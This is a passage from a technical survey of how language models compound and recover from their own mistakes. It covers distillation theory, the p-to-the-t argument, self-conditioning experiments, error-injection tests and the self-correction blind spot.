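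Zhang and colleagues tested realizability on language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one by RL to make a teacher, then trained the original model on that teacher's output. The student could represent the teacher because the two had the same architecture. SFT matched the teacher on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and on two sets of mathematics problems. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When SFT instead used reference solutions to Countdown, or a much stronger model's answers to school mathematics problems, the student was much less accurate than the source it copied.

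The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the student's capacity. A teacher made by training the student with RL starts with the student's behavior, so its traces may contain mostly states that the student would reach on its own. Similarity between the two models might explain the result just as well as realizability does.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that a small student can struggle even with a horizon of 1, where errors have no time to compound. For example, the student may be able to reproduce only one in a thousand of the teacher's solutions. Offline training then needs on the order of a thousand times as many demonstrations to find the useful ones. If the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, training doesn't depend on those rare demonstrations, but the teacher's scores have to favour right answers among the ones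 the student can write.

A student can also do well at a task without closely matching its teacher's text. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, on two years of AIME problems. Response lengths alone showed that the total variation distance between the two models (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses) was at least 30%, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points. A bound based on how closely a student copies its teacher can therefore greatly overstate how much accuracy the student loses.

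### What on-policy training can add

A teacher's mistakes are a separate difficulty. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, note that on-policy distillation often beats SFT in practice even when teacher and student share an architecture. This differs from what Zhang and colleagues found, and misspecification can't explain it, so Sriraman, Liu and colleagues propose noise as the cause. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability η at each step, and the student's goal is to do as well as the good policy would without the noise.

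A demonstration of H steps is then free of noise with probability (1 − η)^H. With η = 0.01, that is about 1 in 150 for 500 steps and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed for offline training grows exponentially with H. With on-policy training it grows only polynomially, because the noise affects the teacher's advice but not the student's next step. They tested models on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. With a noisy teacher, their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat both SFT and the standard version.

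Interaction can also reduce what the student has to represent. A teacher may choose among equally good phrasings in a complicated way, and a student that copies the policy has to learn those choices too. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student able to query its teacher can instead learn from a model of the teacher's value function, which gives the expected reward of each action if the teacher chooses every action after it. The paper also proves that offline training can't do this in general. In its tests on control tasks, the advantage was largest when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's, but the networks were tiny and were not language models.

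Other results from 2026 are less favourable to on-policy distillation. This method usually minimises reverse KL divergence, which compares student and teacher on text that the student writes. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) construct a two-step task on which common versions of the method can fail. A bad policy keeps visiting a state that the good policy would rarely reach but would handle badly. The good policy looks worse when scored on those visits, so training can stay with the bad one. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns from the teacher's traces and reaches the best possible rate for this objective. The constants in this result may grow with H, so it doesn't show that length is harmless.

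Long traces create another hazard when a student learns from several teachers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) shows that minimising the average reverse KL divergence can make the student favour a wrong opening. The objective rewards openings after which the teachers agree on how to continue. If they agree after a wrong opening but disagree after a right one, the wrong opening gains an advantage that can grow with every remaining token.

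### Does success decay as p to the power t?

A popular argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, does not depend on how the model was trained. Suppose each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off the set of correct paths, and later tokens cannot correct the error. An answer of t tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^t, or p^t where p = 1 − e. With e = 0.01, a 500-token answer is right about 0.7% of the time. LeCun was still saying "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

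Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the two assumptions. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The risk also needn't be the same at every token. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token trace carry a 1% risk and the rest are safe, the trace succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk.

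The guarantee from Foster and colleagues also conflicts with a fixed e. Where its conditions hold, the chance that the student ever departs from the teacher has a ceiling that doesn't depend on trace length, so the average risk per token has to fall as traces get longer. But Student B in the constructed example departs from its teacher exactly as p^t predicts. B's answers could still be right, because it might recover after departing.

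A simple model shows how much recovery matters. It is an illustration, not a measurement. At each step a trace is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it slips with probability a, and if it is off track, it recovers with probability r. The chance q of being on track changes from one step to the next according to

$$q_{t+1} = (1-a)\,q_t + r\,(1-q_t)$$

If the trace starts on track, the solution is

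$$q_t = \frac{r}{a+r} + \frac{a}{a+r}\,(1-a-r)^t$$

With no recovery, this reduces to (1 − a)^t, which is LeCun's formula. With any recovery, the second term shrinks to zero and q approaches r/(a + r). The slip rate is 0.01 throughout the table.

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

At a recovery chance of 10%, the chance that the trace is on track comes within one percentage point of its long-run level after about 20 steps, and further steps barely change it. The chance of never having slipped is only 0.7% after 500 steps, but a right answer only requires the trace to be on track at the end. Either halving the slip rate or doubling the recovery rate raises the long-run chance of being on track from 91% to 95%.

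The model is too optimistic for two reasons. First, it leaves out permanent mistakes. If each step also carries a 0.1% risk of one, the 91% falls to 55% after 500 steps and to 0.6% after 5,000, so the decay is again exponential, though slower. Second, it keeps the slip rate constant, whereas a language model may slip more often once its context contains errors.

A single score is not enough to choose between the two formulas. A score of 70% at 6,000 tokens fits both p^t, with e at about 1 in 17,000, and the two-state model, with many pairs of a and r. Their predictions differ when traces get longer but the steps don't get harder. At 12,000 tokens, p^t predicts 49%, while the two-state model predicts little change if q has already settled. Miranda proposes this kind of comparison, fitting a model with recoverable errors alongside the exponential one.

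SFT on teacher traces mainly changes the slip rate a, because nearly every state in those traces is on track. It changes the recovery rate r only through the repairs that the traces happen to contain and whatever the student generalises from other text. Two students could therefore have the same loss on the teacher's traces and the same slip rate of 0.01, yet after 500 steps of their own, one could have a 0.7% chance of being on track and the other a 91% chance.

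## Measurements of how models continue their own mistakes

To test whether mistakes in the context make new ones more likely, researchers change the text a model continues and measure how its next steps change.

### Early remedies and an early doubt

The first papers on exposure bias assumed that errors accumulate and went straight to remedies, beginning with scheduled sampling. Ranzato and colleagues went further and used RL to train models on their own output, rewarding overlap between the finished text and a human reference. The models first learned to copy the references, because a 20-word sentence from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^80 possible forms, far too many to search from a random start. The method beat both ordinary training and scheduled sampling on summarisation, translation and image captioning. But it trained the models both on their own output and on the measure later used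 to grade them, so we can't tell from the better scores how much harm exposure bias had been doing.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the harm caused by exposure bias. They trained a transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue openings written by people and openings written by the model. If errors accumulate, the human openings should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening.

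The effect was almost absent. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with real text, the ratio between the two scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. On one measure of diversity, it rose slightly, from 1.002 to 1.008. Shuffling the words of a human opening did more damage, and the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.10 as the shuffled opening got longer. The model still wrote fairly good text after these openings, and He and colleagues concluded that it could recover by itself from a distorted history.

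However, it was the quality of the prose that recovered. An encyclopedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, and these measures don't check facts. "340 + 68 = 398" is as fluent as the correct sum, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still get every later number wrong.

### Why a predictor may continue a mistake

A language model learns from text by many writers, and the earlier part of a text is evidence about which kind of writer produced it. In a constructed example, 90% of the training texts come from careful writers, who get 1% of their steps wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. Before the first step, a good predictor puts the chance of an error at 3.9%. After one wrong step, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the predicted chance of an error at the next step rises to 23%.

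That inference is correct if somebody else wrote the wrong step, but not if the model sampled the step from its own predictions, because then there is no other writer to infer anything about.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't include this knowledge. In those recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

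As a predictor of the expert, the model works perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly expects a prize there. The trouble starts when the model chooses the box. It picks one at random, adds that choice to its history, and predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The right answer is still one half:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

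The action *a* on the left is treated as an observation, as if the expert had taken it. On the right, do(*a*) is an intervention, an action chosen without knowing what the expert knows. An intervention can affect what happens next, but it is not evidence of where the prize already was. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion.

Outside evidence can correct such a belief, but sometimes not fast enough. Their second example has five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. After one play by the model, the odds that the chosen machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, change by these factors:

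| | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model counts its own choice as evidence | × 18 | × 2 |
| Model counts only the result | × 3 | × 1/3 |

A model that counts its own choices as evidence therefore becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays that machine and loses. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine when the model counted its choices as evidence, while all three ended up mostly on the best machine when it counted only results.

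This argument has limits for a text model. If nothing from outside enters the text, samples from a perfect predictor reproduce the training mixture, so 10% of its traces would be careless, as in the data. Ortega and colleagues also expect little delusion when the observations reveal what the expert knew, as a fully stated mathematics problem should. Their remedy is to have the expert supply its action in response to the learner's own history. DAgger does the same, but with a different justification. Its advantage disappears once the student can predict the expert exactly, whereas the bias that arises when the expert knows something hidden from the student remains no matter how large the student is or how many demonstrations it gets.

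### A running sum over 100 turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect on a task where every step is easy and has one right answer. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model gets a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the model should report 88 and then 57. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors come from carrying out the steps.

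The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The mistakes came from keeping the total up to date, although the models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when each was tested alone.

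To see whether the error rate was rising, they scored each update separately. An update counts as correct if the new total equals the previously reported total plus the right number, even if the previous total was wrong. A single mistake therefore counts only once. The score fell as the runs went on, whereas it would have stayed level if the risk per step were constant, as the p^t argument assumes.

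As a run goes on, the context grows longer and contains more errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured the accuracy of the model's update at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attributed to length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers while keeping the length fixed, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. In an ordinary run, errors could also cluster because some stretches are harder than others, but here the researchers chose the errors themselves.

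Larger models stay more accurate over many turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

The prompt in this task contains all the relevant information, so the strict prize-or-frog argument predicts little trouble. The example with careful and careless writers fits better, since a history full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone who can't add. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models would pick up a pattern of errors through the same ability that lets them pick up patterns from correct examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why their size doesn't protect them.

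Asking the models to recheck the total at every turn gave mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 early on but used up the context window sooner, and Qwen3 with thinking on sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better. This works for a running sum, which requires only the last total, but not for a task that depends on information from 50 turns earlier.

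The effect may also matter in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimate that 20% to 48% of them resemble self-conditioning. This category is broad and includes agents that kept repeating an action that had failed.

### Carrying an error and making new ones

One wrong number can make the rest of a run wrong even if the model's error rate doesn't rise. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger one record at a time and number each line. In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never got the line number wrong. Serval then repeated the task and, around step 100, changed the number in one of the model's own lines to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the altered number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. In another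 20 runs, each message after the change began with the correct count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

The scoring rule in the running-sum study counts no further errors in the uncorrected runs, because each line adds one to the line before it. Likewise, when the student writes "500 − 398 = 102", the 398 is wrong but the subtraction is correct. Self-conditioning would be a different failure, in which the wrong 398 makes the student more likely to get the subtraction wrong too. A model has to notice its earlier mistake to stop carrying it forward, but it could avoid self-conditioning without noticing the mistake.

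Serval's ledger also shows why a rising error rate is weak evidence of self-conditioning. The model had to flag records it had already seen. Its error rate on this task rose about sixfold after step 200, while its line numbers stayed perfect. Some of the new errors were failures to recognise a record from 150 or more steps earlier. Others were false alarms, which became more common as the list of seen records grew. Both kinds of error can happen even if the model's past errors don't influence it. Only an experiment that changes the past errors and holds the rest of the history fixed can distinguish these causes from self-conditioning.

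### Why thinking models escaped

Sinha and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, so each answer came after a reasoning trace. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of wrong answers in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

They suggest two explanations. RL may have made these models less likely to continue whatever is in the context and more likely to get the task right. Or the protection may come from how the conversation is stored. After each turn, the software deletes the reasoning trace and keeps only the answer, so the model can't see its earlier reasoning on the next turn. The traces didn't refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

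The way Qwen's developers trained these models complicates the first. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models went through the full four-stage process, which includes two stages of RL. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) identifies the flagships as the models with 32 and 235 billion parameters. The models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were students, trained first on their teachers' outputs and then by on-policy distillation from a flagship. According to the report, this took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. So of the four Qwen3 sizes in the running-sum study, only the 32-billion-parameter model had gone through RL itself.

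This weakens the RL explanation but doesn't refute it, because the students may have picked up the relevant habit from their RL-trained teachers. The students were also trained on their own attempts, so their success doesn't show that imitating traces would have been enough.

Qwen3 uses the same weights with thinking on or off, and a developer turns thinking off by placing an empty thinking block before the answer. The models self-condition with thinking off, which counts against any explanation based on training alone. The on-policy distillation covered both modes, so practice on their own direct answers had not protected the students when thinking was off. That practice may never have included a long history of wrong answers, but the same is probably true of their practice with thinking on. The protection has to come from the trace or from something that goes with it, such as the deletion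 of old traces.

Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3's accuracy fell as errors in its history increased, even when it worked step by step. The history contained written working with deliberate errors. They had to keep this old working in the history because Gemma 3 stopped writing out its steps when they removed it. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 therefore differed both in their training and in what stayed in the context, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. A cleaner test would keep thinking on in Qwen3 and leave faulty old traces in its history.

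If deletion is the explanation, it does little to help a student model in the middle of a problem, because software removes a trace only between turns.

### Wrong drafts and wrong answers in the prompt

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing test. It gave reasoning models a problem with one or two failed solutions and told them to verify each solution before writing a new one. The failed solutions came from strong open models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time. The table gives accuracy on ten such problems from AIME 2024, with 16 attempts at each.

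| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 33.1% | 11.9% | 8.1% |

Thinking therefore does not reliably protect a model against errors in its context, and neither does RL. Qwen3-32B went through the full training process, including RL, and its accuracy still fell by 24 percentage points when it was given a single wrong draft. GPT-5's accuracy barely fell here, and its largest loss on the four competition sets was about six points. Ten problems are a small sample, and on one of the other sets Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the drafts than without them. But Qwen3-8B also fell from 76% to 33% on 653 instances of the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four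 numbers.

For the Game of 24, the researchers represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and measured how different two solutions were by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions whose trees were closer to the draft's than their unaided solutions were. Accuracy still dropped on most of the tasks when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. Among attempts where a model had itself correctly rejected the draft, OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered much or all of their accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its unaided level. Evidently, at least some models can recognize a mistake and still be influenced by it.

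Most of this evidence concerns other models' mistakes. When GPT-OSS-20B had to revise its own previous solution repeatedly, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved with more attempts.

Wrong answers in earlier turns can also reduce accuracy, even without faulty reasoning attached. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the model's earlier turns and asked the same question again. Accuracy on spatial-reasoning problems fell by an average of 37% across three commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking turned on and limited to 2,048 tokens. Smaller open models did worse as the number of wrong turns rose from one to five, and they tended to repeat the error they had been shown. After two wrong turns on four-option questions, between 45% and 87% of their wrong choices matched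 the inserted error, depending on the model, compared with the third expected by chance.

This conflicts with the running-sum result less directly than it may seem to, because the tests differ. In Nam and colleagues' test, the old answer is a candidate answer to the current question, so the model can always repeat it, whereas each turn of the running sum has a new answer. Still, an earlier answer can influence the answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measures how far it shifts the model's answer to a second, unrelated question.

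Nam and colleagues also tested whether RL makes small models that answer without a long trace more resistant to mistakes already in their context. Where RL helped, it helped much more when the training prompts contained wrong answers. After three wrong turns, Gemma 2 2B averaged 22% on three reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary RL raised this to 29%, and RL with inserted errors raised it to 46%. Qwen3-4B stayed near 59% on those benchmarks with either kind of RL. On three tests of social reasoning, ordinary RL raised its average only from 46% to 47%, while RL with inserted errors raised it to 65%.

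## Tests that write a mistake into a model's reasoning

When a student makes a mistake halfway through a trace, the mistake is part of its current reasoning, unlike the wrong drafts and old answers in those experiments. Researchers can set up this situation by *error injection*, in which they write the first part of the trace themselves, include a mistake, and let the model continue.

### How error injection works

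A typical test has five steps.

1. Choose problems that the model can usually solve, and record its accuracy when nobody interferes.
2. Write the beginning of a trace that contains a wrong or irrelevant passage.
3. Put this text where the model's own reasoning would start, and leave the reasoning unfinished. Researchers call this *prefilling*.
4. Let the model continue to a final answer.
5. Compare its accuracy with the undisturbed runs.

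Since the model's state is just the text so far, an inserted passage has the same standing as one the model generated.

The table shows the layout for an example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18.

| Part of the text, in order | Content | Writer |
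|---|---|---|
| Question | The egg problem | Researcher |
| Marker that opens the reasoning | | Researcher |
| Inserted passage | Janet uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs a day | Researcher |
| Rest of the reasoning | Continues from the 6, or corrects it | Model |
| Marker that closes the reasoning | | Model |
| Final answer | $20 if the model carries the 6 forward, $18 if it recovers | Model |

When researchers inject a mistake, they know where it is and that the model can solve the problem without it. If they waited for the model to make its own mistakes, they would have to check every step of many long traces to find them. Those mistakes also tend to fall on problems that are hard for the model, so a failure to recover may only show that the problem was too hard. In the two-state model of slips and repairs, injection puts the trace off track, and the outcome then depends mostly on the recovery rate r.

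### Which errors are easiest to repair

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, collected correct solutions to school word problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They changed a number in a solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model that wrote the solution continue from there. They checked by hand that carrying the changed number forward would give a wrong answer.

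They compared GPT-4's recovery from three kinds of error. The recovery rate here is the share of trials that ended in the right answer, and the ranges cover four sets of problems.

| Inserted error | Where the right number can be found | GPT-4's recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| A number copied wrongly from earlier text | Still in the earlier text | 95–99% |
| A wrong result of a calculation | Nowhere, so the model has to redo the calculation | 74–79% |
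| A wrong result that a later step has already used | Nowhere, and two places in the text now agree on the wrong number | 26–54% |

In the running example, a student that has just written 398 for 340 + 68 is in the second row, and it moves to the third once it has written "500 − 398". In the two-state model, every off-track step had the same chance of recovery, but in these figures that chance appears to drop quickly if a model doesn't catch the mistake at once.

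Models recovered from large errors more often than from small ones. On the GSM8K set of school math problems, Llama 3 recovered in 32% of trials when the wrong number was 1 too high and in 79% when it was 101 too high. For GPT-4, the rates were 79% and 98%.

Misspellings before the error also helped models recover. Yee and colleagues replaced ten non-digit characters in that text, and Claude 3 Opus then recovered in 98% to 100% of trials, compared with 62% to 70% without the misspellings. The other two models gained between 5 and 13 percentage points. In the running-sum experiment, errors in the history led to more errors, but that experiment measured new errors rather than recovery from an existing one. Signs of carelessness could make a model more likely to produce a new error and also more likely to doubt a number that is already there. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes had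 a weaker effect, and Llama 3 recovered less often when asked on two of the four problem sets.

The position of the error also matters. In the derivation of the quadratic bound, an early mistake counts for more than a late one because it can spoil more steps. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, inserted errors at different points in correct solutions and found that later errors spoiled the final answer more often. The two results are compatible because a solution gets one score at the end, and a model that errs early has more steps left to correct the mistake.

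### Recognising a bad passage and recovering from it

A model can't correct a passage on purpose unless it can tell that something is wrong with it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested error detection and recovery separately, using the same set of passages, of four kinds, for both. They mainly tested five of DeepSeek's students, the R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The 2,064 questions came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

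| Kind of passage | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | They wrote 15 rambling passages that contain no facts about any problem |
| Irrelevant | They took a trace that solves a different question |
| Misdirecting | They had a model alter the question slightly, then took a trace that solves the altered version |
| Incorrect | They took a trace on the right question, by a 1.5-billion-parameter student, that ends in a wrong answer |

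For example, one question asks for the value of a polynomial at 8. Its irrelevant passage is about photosynthesis, and its misdirecting passage evaluates a similar polynomial at 6. The researchers also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting traces to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length.

In the recognition test, the model saw the question and the passage and had to judge whether the passage was useful. The models did well on everything except the incorrect passages. Larger models did better, and the large ones were nearly perfect on irrelevant passages. Incorrect passages were hard to recognise even for models that could solve the questions themselves.

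When the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning, every kind reduced accuracy. Without these insertions, all five models averaged above 70%. Accuracy fell most with irrelevant passages, incorrect passages and full-length misdirecting ones. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

The usual advantage of larger models was also reversed when the inserted passage was short. After an irrelevant passage made up of 10% of a trace, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although the largest was better at recognising such passages and at solving the questions. The smaller models' advantage shrank as the passages got longer and disappeared when they were full length. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other model families: s1.1, which learned to reason by fine-tuning, and EXAONE Deep, whose training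 included RL. These results fit the earlier suggestion that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains.

The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's successes and 30 of its failures from tests with short irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed while reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it returned to the right question only when it wrote the final response, and in 5 it got the answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the irrelevant problem to the end. The model appeared to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked only steps within the wrong problem, never whether it was solving the right one. Counting words such as "wait" would therefore have classed nearly all these failures as self-correcting.

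Two prompting methods did little to close the gap. An instruction to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages and by 2 to 13 points for the rest. Even so, accuracy after those first two kinds of passage reached at most about half its undisturbed level.

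Comparing recognition with recovery is slightly unfair, because the recognition test includes a pointed question, such as whether the passage solves the given problem or a different one, and the recovery test has no such prompt. But a student that makes a mistake in use doesn't get a prompt either, so the recovery test is closer to the situation that matters. Some of its passages are unrealistic, however. A student working on a polynomial is very unlikely to start writing about photosynthesis, so the most striking result, the one about size, concerns a mistake that hardly ever arises on its own. The incorrect passages are more realistic, since they come from a smaller student of the same teacher, and the models recovered poorly from those as well.

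### The same error from the user or from the model

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may be unable to recognize it, or may be able to recognize it but fail to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separates these cases by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. For example, if the user proposes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objects and explains that the sum is 2. If the model's own response starts with the 3, the same model may end its turn without adding anything.

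Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot is 1 if the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user, and is set to 0 if the model never corrects the user's version. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error came from the user and in 1.9% when it was in the model's own text. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

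The benchmark has 286 trivial questions (such as which letter follows A), 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning trace. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Where the error stands | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
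|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own text, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the model's own text, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

The averages combine models with very different correction rates. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own text, while Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, corrected 0.4%.

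Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on the harder problems and 97% on school mathematics, but the gap is only 16 percentage points on the harder problems, compared with 63 on school mathematics. The gap is small on the harder problems because the model corrects only 18.1% of the user's errors there.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. The models could therefore already correct most of these errors but did not do so unprompted. However, every passage in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark would not penalize a model that objected to everything. In use, a student that reconsidered each step would sometimes change a correct step to a wrong one.

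Besides the source of the error, the two versions also differ in whether the model can stop. "The answer is 3" is a complete response, so a model can end there, while a user's message always calls for a reply. Adding "Wait" both raises a doubt and removes the option of stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot change who states the error without also changing where it appears in the conversation.

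An experiment on the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of two small models supports the idea that this difference in roles matters. Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations in the two versions, then shifted the activations at the end of an error in the model's own text towards the user version. At one strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, whereas a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" also leads to many more corrections but hardly moves the activations in this direction, so at least two fairly separate processes seem to be involved.

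### Correction words and the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training texts, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. People who write example answers for a model, or choose between answers, prefer polished ones. To check this, Tsui counted seven expressions, including "wait", "hold on" and "but", in sets of training examples. In five widely used instruction sets, the median example contained none of them and the 95th-percentile example contained one. In two collections of traces from reasoning models, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, the medians were 30 and 170. Like DeepSeek's count of reflective words, these counts are only a rough guide to how often mistakes are actually fixed.

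A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning for two passes over 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%.

| Problems | Accuracy, error in own text | Accuracy, error in user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 83% → 9% |
| School mathematics | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97% → 35% |
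| Harder mathematics | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 89% → 21% |

Part of the reduction comes from the formula. On the first two sets, the model got worse at correcting the user's errors, which shrinks the blind spot even if nothing else changes. But the large gains in the first column are direct evidence of better recovery. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model must have learned a general habit of correction rather than particular facts.

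The student learned to correct many inserted errors that it had previously left alone. It was trained only to imitate other models' traces and never practised on its own mistakes.

DeepSeek's students, which were trained on far more traces, also had small blind spots, on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models they were built on. After an error in its own text, R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 85% of the trivial questions right, 92% of the school problems and 66% of the harder ones. But Yang and colleagues found that the same model recovers poorly from inserted passages that are incorrect or irrelevant. Tsui's errors sit in short answers or short worked solutions, while many of Yang and colleagues' passages are long traces that include checks and a conclusion. GPT-4 had trouble with errors that later steps had already used, which suggests that the amount of text built on a mistake could account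 for much of the difference in results.

Models with a thinking mode again behave differently when it is off. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% across the three sets when the error was in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning thinking on, to 89.4%. As with the running sum, whatever Qwen3 learned about handling errors in one mode did not carry over to the other.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

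A model can reach the right answer without correcting the error in its trace. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write short openings that end in an arithmetic error, as in the egg problem, and inserted them into the reasoning of four models. They scored the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately. In the egg problem, R1-Distill-32B kept the inserted error, 3 + 4 = 6, and concluded in its reasoning that Janet makes $20. After the marker that closes the reasoning, it wrote the solution again with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right answer, $18.

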